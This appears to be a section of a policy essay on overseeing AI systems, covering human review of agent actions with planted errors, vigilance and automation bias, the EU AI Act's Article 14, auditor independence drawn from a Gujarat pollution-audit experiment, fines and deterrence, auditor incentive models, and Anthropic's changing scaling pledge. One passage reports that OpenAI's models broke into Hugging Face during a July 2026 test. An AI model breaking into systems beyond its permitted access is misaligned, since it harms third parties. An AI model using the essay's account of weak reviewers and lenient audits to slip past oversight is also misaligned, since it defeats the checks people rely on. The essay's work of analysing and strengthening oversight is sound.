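| Harmful actions approved | 6 | 2 |
| Safe actions stopped by mistake | About 100 | About 100 |
| Share of the 10,000 actions approved | 98.96% | 98.92% |
| Planted errors caught | 24 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Detection rates consistent with that score | 29% to 53% | 68% to 88% |

The first reviewer lets through three times as many harmful actions, but the two reviewers' approval rates are almost identical. A manager who looked only at approvals could not tell them apart, and the harm might take months to come to light. The difference is clear from how many of the planted errors each reviewer catches.

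The last row gives 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true detection rates that fit each score reasonably well. Across the better reviewer's range, between one and three of the ten harmful actions would get past her in an average month. The deployer would need about 240 planted errors to halve the width of that range. Her results would also vary a lot by chance from month to month. Even if her true rate is exactly 80%, she will catch all ten harmful actions in only about one month in nine.

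A retraining rule like the one at airports therefore needs to allow for chance. If the deployer retrained everyone who caught fewer than 45 of the 60 planted actions, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would fail about one time in eight. It would be fairer to combine several months of scores before acting on them. The deployer must also make sure a planted action never runs, even if a reviewer approves it.

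Sixty planted errors are enough for a rough measurement but probably too few to keep reviewers alert. Harmful and planted actions together would make up only 0.7% of the queue, whereas Becker and colleagues raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach even 10%, this deployer would have to plant about 1,100 errors. At 30 seconds per action, that would add nine hours to the 83 hours the review already takes.

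### Breaks, smaller queues and a judgement made in advance

Deployers can also send reviewers fewer actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people those that are irreversible or unfamiliar, or that affect the outside world. If the rules sent the reviewer 500 of the 10,000 actions, including nine of the ten harmful ones, the harmful share of her queue would rise from 0.1% to 1.8%, and she could spend ten minutes on each action in the same total time. The tenth harmful action would go through unreviewed, so the deployer would also need to check a sample of the actions the rules allowed.

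Breaks are the best-supported remedy for fading attention. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline, and so could feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* also describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. EU aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing. An AI deployer could rotate reviewers between approvals and other work, and set a maximum number of approvals per hour for each level of risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes such limits and recording how long reviewers spend on each item, but it reports no trials of these measures.

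Rotation does little about automation bias, because a fresh reviewer still sees the machine's answer first. One remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see that answer. The nurse who reviews drafted replies could read the patient's message and note what the answer must contain before she opens the draft. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs of this sort on 199 people and found that the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a hospital should expect complaints.

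Judging first can also make people too attached to their own view. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the tool less often, whether the tool was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. The method therefore suits tasks where a wrong approval does much more harm than a needless objection. A busy hospital could use the method on a random tenth of drafts, which would also show how often nurses and the model disagree.

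Reviewers are also more careful when they expect to have to explain their decisions. In a simulated flying task, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found less automation bias among students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to justify how they decided, and not only how things turned out. This is a reason to hold reviewers accountable for the process they follow. Outcomes are a poor measure of a reviewer's care when only ten in 10,000 actions are harmful, because a careless reviewer can easily go a month without missing one and a careful reviewer can still miss something serious.

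As with the release manager's decisions, a supervisor could pick a few approvals at random, in this case every week, and ask the reviewer what she opened and compared before approving each one. The supervisor could check much of her answer against software records.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI systems, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, as SAIG explains in an online commentary. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Deployers must assign competent, trained people to the task. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm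 a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness is a modest goal, since urging people to concentrate did not help Mackworth's observers, and chatbot users who felt more alert after seeing warnings did not check significantly more. The article requires neither a minimum detection rate nor planted errors, so a deployer could train its reviewers and give them a stop button without finding out how many harmful proposals they approve.

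These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary of the original proposal, lists human oversight among the delayed obligations. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the final dates. High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A programming agent or a tool that drafts routine messages may fall into neither group, in which case Article 14 would not apply to it.

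### Errors that nobody thought to plant

When every planted display in the letter experiments contained the same one of the two targets, the students got better at finding that target but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often. Nurses at a hospital that plants wrong doses may therefore learn to look for wrong doses but miss a reply that overlooks a patient's hint of suicidal thoughts.

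Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, professional screeners judged 34% of the planted images unrealistic in some way, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. The problem affected 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat inside a bag. An AI deployer could make its tests harder to recognise by replaying real near misses from its own records and regularly changing the kinds of error it plants.

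Planting several kinds of error makes the estimate for each kind less precise. If the 60 planted errors cover five kinds, there are only 12 of each, and a reviewer who catches ten of the 12 could have a true catch rate for that kind of anywhere from 55% to 95%. A more basic problem is that a deployer can plant only errors that someone there already recognises as errors. The better reviewer's 80% catch rate applies to the kinds of action the deployer tested, and she may catch far fewer harmful actions that look like ordinary work even to an expert.

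## Auditors, inspections and penalties

A deployer that plants errors in its own review queue to test its reviewers also chooses the errors and holds the results. Outsiders learn how well the reviewers perform only if the company tells them or lets someone inspect, usually an auditor. In most industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor.

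An auditor's wish to be rehired can distort a report even if nobody takes a bribe. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that accountants find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. AI evaluation leaves plenty of room for such bias. If a model refuses 97 of 100 dangerous requests, somebody has to decide whether the other three are a serious failure or a quirk of the test. An auditor who hopes to come back next year has a reason to call them a quirk.

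The best evidence on what happens when somebody removes this conflict comes from Indian factories.

### An experiment with 473 factories

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Regulators, auditors and plants still agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. Proper sampling at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the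 samples.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment the researchers ran with the board. They randomly moved about half of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers chose at random. The auditor was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Technicians from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the technicians'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

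Late in the second year, the technicians also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported particulate matter (soot and dust from the boiler chimney) within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, and just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit, at 73% of them. The technicians found that 59% of the plants were above the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors cannot explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one.

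Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarge the average effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

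The experiment tested the new system only as a package, because it had too few plants to test each part separately. Some parts would probably fail alone. A flat fee does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and repeat visits do little if lenient auditors still get more work. Paying auditors for accuracy may have had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants in the new system drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. But accuracy pay began at the same time for every auditor in the new system, so something else could have caused the jump.

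The researchers also raised the money for the central pool, so the plants did not have to pay. When Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015, it used software to assign auditors at random and made plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL does not report a measured effect for the statewide version.

Part of this would carry over to AI easily. A second team could rerun 20% of an auditor's tests on a stored copy of the same model, which is simpler than climbing a chimney to repeat a reading. If the auditor had misreported five results, the second team would have about a 67% chance of rerunning at least one of those tests, but only a 20% chance if the auditor had misreported one. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because perhaps only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most capable models, so a developer could often guess which one was coming. Rerunning tests also can't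 verify a judgement, such as whether a company gave its safety team's objections a fair hearing.

### Who chooses, who pays and who looks again

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty. It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Administration officials have since met the companies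 to follow up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord's main weakness is that it leaves the word "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but her description fits the accord's wording.

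In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see confidential material such as training processes and governance records, to interview staff, and to examine how the whole company makes safety decisions. They grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence the results deserve. At the first level the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the fourth the auditor could rule out serious deception. They place the best current practice at the first level, recommend the second for leading developers soon, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

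| | Ordinary Gujarat audits | Gujarat experiment | White House accord | Proposals of Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | Not specified, so probably the company | Left open, with standard terms to stop companies shopping around |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Not specified, so probably the company | Left open, with a call to explore alternatives to payment by the company |
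| Who re-checks the work | The regulator, but rarely in earnest | Technicians, for 20% of readings | Nobody named | An "auditor of auditors" |
| Who sees the results | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The board committee | The board and executives in full, regulators in some cases, the public in summary |
| What a bad auditor risks | Losing its certificate, on paper | Lower pay in the second year, and possibly its certificate | Nothing specified | Losing its accreditation |

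Several of the proposals resemble rules that Gujarat already had. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. Gujarat had certificates and compulsory rotation, but its auditors, whom the plants paid, still invented readings. This suggests that payment and re-checking deserve more attention than credentials. The "auditor of auditors" would help most if it repeated some of the work itself. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies, although those companies still pay their auditors.

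AI evaluators depend on developers for more than money. METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has relied on them for free access and computing credits. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its August 2025 report on GPT-5. METR employees are among the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which says that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. Paying evaluators from a central pool would solve the payment problem, but developers could still decide which evaluators get access.

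In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see objections and near misses that never reach a formal report. But working alongside the people they assess might also lead them to adopt those people's view of problems such as a late test result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long accepted this risk by keeping inspectors stationed at nuclear plants, though it employs them itself and moves them on after at most seven years. An AI company could accept evaluators whom an outside body selects, pays and rotates. They would need the right to publish without the company's approval and to stay on after an unwelcome finding.

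### What governments have tried

California lawmakers have tried several ways to regulate AI audits. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but does not require an audit. Two other bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used certification as a defence in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, to which anyone could report their misconduct.

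The defence in SB 813 would have made a certificate valuable to developers, but also given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A register like the one in AB 1405 costs little and makes bad auditors easier to trace, but nobody re-checks their work unless someone complains. State laws of this kind also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws and asked for a proposal for Congress to override many of them.

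Government inspectors don't need the developer's repeat business, but they face other pressures. The federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a May 2026 draft allowed 90 days for federal review of powerful models, but the order Trump signed allows 30. The article cites a consultant who says Trump put off signing the 90-day version after industry objected. A shorter review may be adequate for some models, but it leaves inspectors less time to repeat a doubtful test.

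### Probability times penalty

An accurate audit changes a company's behaviour only if a bad result has consequences. In the standard economic account, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a company that weighs only money will break a rule when the gain is larger than the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of paying it.

Under the EU AI Act, for example, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Suppose skipping a required evaluation lets a provider launch early and earn an extra 0.25% of its turnover.

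| Annual turnover | Highest possible fine | Gain from skipping the evaluation | Chance of a fine needed to cancel the gain, at the ceiling | The same, if the fine is a tenth of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | €0.5 million | 3.3% | 33% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €1.25 million | 8.3% | 83% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €50 million | 8.3% | 83% |

A fine of €600 million may not deter a company from skipping an evaluation to gain €50 million, because the regulator must examine the right records, find the violation and prove it. If the regulator examines 20% of launches, finds 60% of the violations in them and can prove half of those, the chance of a fine is 6%. The expected fine is then €36 million, which is less than the gain. Examining 40% of launches would double the expected fine to €72 million without any change in the law.

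In a 2013 review of research on crime, Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people more reliably than the severity of the sentence. Behaviour analysts would expect this, because when punishments are rare, as accidents are, most violations bring only rewards. A 50% chance of losing €60 million therefore seems likely to deter more than a 5% chance of losing €600 million, although the expected loss is €30 million in both cases.

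A large company can employ people to calculate the expected fine for a violation, so findings about burglars may not apply to it. But an individual still decides whether to skip a test. That person may have left by the time the Commission acts, and the shareholders will pay the fine. A check that will probably expose the missing result within a month is much harder for that person to ignore.

Studies of other industries suggest that companies respond to enforcement. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that when an American state fined one paper mill for water pollution, violations across the state's mills fell by about two-thirds over the following year. Milder sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. David Levine and colleagues (2012) found that injuries were 9.4% lower at Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for a safety inspection than at similar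 workplaces it had not picked.

Inspecting more often is not enough if violations go unpunished. In Gujarat, the same economists increased the number of inspections at some plants and reported in 2018 that average pollution hardly changed. The board mostly punished extreme violations, and the extra inspections uncovered few of those. If an AI regulator doubled its inspections but punished only disasters, compliance might hardly improve either.

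### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also weaken the sense that a rule is an obligation. For example, parents at Israeli day-care centres came late more often after Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini introduced a fine of ten shekels per child for delays of more than ten minutes, when a place cost about 1,400 shekels a month. Before the fine, a parent who came late imposed on a teacher and did not know how she or the centre might react if it kept happening. Once the fine was in place, parents knew that being late would cost them a trivial amount. Removing the fine after 12 weeks did not restore that uncertainty, which may be why lateness stayed high.

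The fine in their study was small, known in advance and the same on every occasion, and parents who paid it faced no further consequences. A much larger fine would presumably have made them arrive on time, so the result does not mean that fines generally backfire.

A fine on an AI company could easily have all of these features. California's SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. A developer that expects an early launch to earn $50 million could treat that as a fee, and its lawyers could discuss what non-compliance would cost instead of whether to comply. Even EU fines might be treated this way if the Commission usually imposed a small fraction of the maximum. The table above shows that a fine of €60 million would have to be very likely before it outweighed the €50 million gain.

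A price can be acceptable when little harm is at stake, as when a company files a routine report a week late and pays for the regulator's extra work. It is a bad substitute for a rule when the harm could be far larger than anything the company can pay, or when nobody can estimate it. Regulators then need sanctions that a company cannot simply budget for, such as penalties that rise steeply with repetition or an order to take a model off the market. The AI Act allows the Commission to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Gujarat's board used a comparable power in the year before the experiment, when it cut off water or electricity at least once to about one in ten of the plants. This helps to explain why the operators of the dirtiest plants cared what the auditors wrote.

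### Paying auditors for what they catch

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) presents a mathematical model in which paying auditors a bounty for every violation they find fails as a remedy for lenient auditing.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to be careful, which means investing in good tools. A careful auditor detects unsafe development 60% of the time but earns one unit less profit than a careless one, who detects nothing. Companies race in pairs for a large prize. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when they see that their auditor is careful. Unsafe companies work faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains, and a company that is caught has to slow down. Auditors and companies tend to copy peers who earn more.

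The government cannot directly tell good auditors from bad ones, so it has to pay them by results. A bounty scheme pays an auditor 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. A scheme that Bova et al. call vigilant incentives pays every auditor 1.2 units, but the government takes the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. If an auditor's two competing companies are both unsafe, it has to catch both to keep the payment. It has a 0.6 chance of catching each, so its chance of catching both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The table gives the auditors' profits.

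| What the companies do | Careful auditor, bounty | Careless auditor, bounty | Careful auditor, vigilant payment | Careless auditor, vigilant payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The most important row is the middle one, where companies adapt to their auditor. A careful auditor then never meets an unsafe company, so she earns no bounty for the violations she prevents. Raising the bounty to 2 units makes careful auditing profitable while companies are always unsafe, but she makes a loss again once they begin to behave. In the simulations, auditors under a bounty gave up investing and the companies stayed unsafe. Under vigilant payments, many auditors invested, but not all did because, as the bottom row shows, a careless auditor collects the same payment without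 the expense if every company is safe regardless. Standards therefore slip until companies start taking risks again.

These results hold in the model's dilemma zone, where companies choose to be unsafe although they would be collectively better off if all were safe. If unsafe companies work s times as fast and the prize is large, the zone covers disaster risks between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, that is from 33% to about 78%. Below the zone, the basic model classes slowing companies down as over-regulation because it includes only the companies' own gains and losses. This classification is hard to accept when the chance of disaster might be 30%. When Bova et al. added harm to the public worth a fifth of the technology's benefits, over-regulation largely stopped being a concern.

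Two assumptions limit what a regulator can learn from the model. The first is that companies can see how careful their auditor is before they decide how to act, which secret re-checks would make harder. The second is that the government can find violations the auditor missed, since otherwise it could never take the payment back. It would need its own inspectors for this, so it would still have to understand the technology even with private auditing.

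The accuracy pay in Gujarat avoided this problem in a different way. Auditors earned the bonus by matching the technicians' readings, whether those showed high or low pollution, so they could earn it even at a clean plant. An AI auditor could earn a similar bonus when a second team reproduces her results. This would give her no reason to exaggerate a fault, whereas a bounty might.

### Customers who stop checking

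Users can also discipline developers by checking a product and leaving if it is unsafe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game between users and developers, and defines trust as checking less often. A check might mean verifying a chatbot's answer or reading an external audit of the system.

In the main example, a user and a developer meet ten times. The developer gains 4 units each time the user adopts the product, gives up 0.5 each time to make it safe, and receives a penalty if it is unsafe. The user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Some users always adopt the product and some never do. Others check every time and leave when they find it unsafe. A fourth group checks every time until it has seen three safe results in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time.

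If the penalty is only 0.1, a safe developer earns 3.5 per encounter with a user who never checks, while an unsafe one earns 3.9. If the user checks, the unsafe developer makes only one sale in ten encounters, and its average falls to 0.39. Checking therefore makes safety the more profitable choice even when the legal penalty is small.

Once developers make safe products, users who check find no problems and get the same product as users who don't, but spend more effort. Users then stop checking, and unsafe products become profitable again. In the simulations, developers stayed safe when checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When a check reduced it by 0.5 units, an eighth of what a safe product was worth, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. When the reduction was 1 unit, users first trusted developers without checking, then abandoned the product after developers exploited them,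 and the developers remained unsafe.

A penalty larger than the 0.5 cost of safety breaks the cycle, because developers then do better by being safe even when nobody checks. The model penalises every unsafe sale, but a real regulator will miss some violations, so it has to compare the cost of safety with the expected fine. Even a high penalty may not revive a market that users have already left, since developers without customers gain nothing from being safe and have no sales to be fined for. Bashir and colleagues conclude that regulators should keep the cost of checking low as well as punish violations. For a hospital buying an AI system, a short audit report that states what the auditor did and did not examine would lower that cost more than a long one that needs an expert to interpret it.

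The model assumes that each developer is either safe or unsafe throughout a relationship. It therefore leaves out the case a trusting user should fear most, a developer who behaves well for three rounds and then cuts corners once the user has relaxed. The model also assumes that all the harm falls on the user. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the victim was another company, and no amount of checking by OpenAI's customers would have protected it. Customers have little reason to leave over harm to others, so regulators and courts have to provide the deterrence.

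## Public promises and public rankings

Fines and audits put pressure on a company from outside. A company can also put pressure on itself by making public promises, so that breaking them becomes expensive or embarrassing. Outsiders can add to the embarrassment by ranking companies on how safely they behave. AI developers have faced pressure from both promises and rankings since 2023.

### Promises that cost something to break

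A commitment device is an arrangement by which an actor penalises or prevents its own later change of mind. In a hard device, the actor forfeits money or control. A developer could, for example, place $500 million with a trustee who must give it away if a model ships before its required tests are complete. In a soft device, only the actor's reputation suffers. Forecasts ("we expect to finish the tests by June") and statements of intent ("we plan to test every model") are not commitment devices, because a person can be wrong or change her plans without breaking her word.

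People usually want such a device because of present bias. Economists often model this bias by multiplying all future costs and benefits by a number below one, called β, while counting present ones in full. Suppose a release manager with a β of 0.6 must decide next quarter whether to run an extra test. The test will take 6 units of effort and delay that quarter and save 8 units the quarter after.

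| When she judges the test | What it seems worth to her | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Today, with cost and benefit both in the future | 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2 | Run it |
| Next quarter, with the cost immediate | (0.6 × 8) − 6 = −1.2 | Skip it |

The test will be as good an idea next quarter as it is today, but by then she will feel its full burden. If she arranges today to lose more than 1.2 units immediately whenever she skips a test, she will run it. A penalty that arrives one quarter later has to exceed 2 units, because she discounts the penalty too. But she will arrange a penalty only if she foresees that she would otherwise skip the test.

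Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported a field trial of a hard commitment device in 2010. A bank in the Philippines offered randomly chosen smokers an account into which they paid their own money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers accepted the offer. Smokers who were offered the account, including those who refused it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers in the control group. The difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points on average.

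So the device helped people who wanted it, but most people didn't want it. The bank held the money and a laboratory decided who had kept their word, arrangements that few company promises include.

### Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a post explaining the policy's latest rewrite, Anthropic (2026) describes the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

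The pledge always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, and many readers took the pledge to be binding. The table draws on Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026) and Williams and Freund's analysis.

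| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Safeguards required at each capability level, with a pause if they are not ready |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Broader escape clause; time between evaluations extended from three months to six |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | A new weapons threshold; the threshold for automated AI research split into two |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Sophisticated insiders removed from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
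| February 2026 | 3.0 | Pause pledge dropped; public roadmap and regular risk reports added |
| April to May 2026 | 3.1 to 3.3 | A statement that Anthropic remains free to pause; more power over outside review for the trust that helps oversee the company |

Anthropic lengthened the interval in version 2.0 after finishing one round of evaluations three days late. It also disclosed that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and it judged that the three-month interval led to rushed testing. The change concerning insiders came in the same month that Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. Each amendment had a reason, but a commitment device is much weaker if the party it binds can change the terms partway through, as it would be if a smoker could rewrite the nicotine test halfway through the six months.

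In February 2026 Anthropic gave a mixed verdict on the old policy. The policy had pushed staff to build better classifiers, the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers had drawn on them. But Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning the pledge. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done little. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Here Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which described its own top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

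Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 safeguards but moves protection against theft by governments into the industry-wide recommendations. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic grades in public but does not regard as hard commitments, so they are close to statements of intent. Anthropic accepts, however, that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

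Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later came to agree with much of it. They thought it was better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise Anthropic would not follow, and they valued the new risk reports. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before deploying very capable models.

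Other critics were harsher. Writing for the Midas Project, a group that tracks such promises, Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient". She also points out that Anthropic had written a separate, thinner document to satisfy California's SB 53, which fines developers for breaking their own published frameworks. The fines therefore covered the few promises in that document and not Anthropic's more detailed ones. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) complained of a "moving goalpost". The institute advised Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn theirs.

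Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one roadmap goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters and compared the system with outsiders competing for rewards. Anthropic itself set the goal and assessed the result.

### Weak will or strong rivals

Commitment devices address weakness of will. If Anthropic dropped its pledge because of competition rather than weakness of will, a stronger device of the same kind would not have helped.

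The earlier example of the extra test shows why. If nobody is present-biased, the test is worth 8 − 6 = 2 units to a company. When two rival companies face this choice and only one tests, the other launches sooner and takes 5 units of business from it. The table shows the first company's result.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 2 | −3 |
| Company skips | 5 | 0 |

Whatever its rival does, each company gains 3 units by skipping the tests. Both therefore skip them and get nothing, although each would get 2 units if both tested. A company that bound itself to test would lose 3 units whenever its rival skipped, so even a manager with perfect self-control would refuse to make that commitment. A penalty of more than 3 units for skipping, applied to both companies, solves the problem because each then does better by testing. A promise to test if the rival does could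 also work, provided each company can see what the other is doing. The real race has more than two companies, and one just behind the leader may think its chances of winning are too good to want any agreement.

Anthropic's own explanation is competition. Williams and Freund summarise it as a collective action problem, in which a careful company that slows down alone lets less careful ones take the lead. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Any company would prefer this explanation to admitting weakness, so it needs checking against what Anthropic did.

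The timing fits either account. In 2023 a pause was a remote possibility. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. A present-biased company would promise a distant sacrifice and withdraw as it came near, just as the release manager does. But a company watching its rivals would also wait to withdraw until the pledge was about to require a sacrifice.

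The limits a company will accept for the distant future are a better guide. A company that distrusts only its future self should be willing to bind itself today for 2030, whatever its rivals do, while one that fears its rivals should refuse to be bound alone but welcome a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic's position is closer to the second. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November 2026 for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But asking for a law takes little effort, and in March Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic was lobbying for regulation less than its own argument required.

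Part of the failure arose because Anthropic's evaluations, unlike the smokers' test, often gave no clear answer. This problem was separate from will or rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, since finding otherwise could have forced a pause, though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. A bonus for having no incidents creates the same pressure to report that nothing is wrong.

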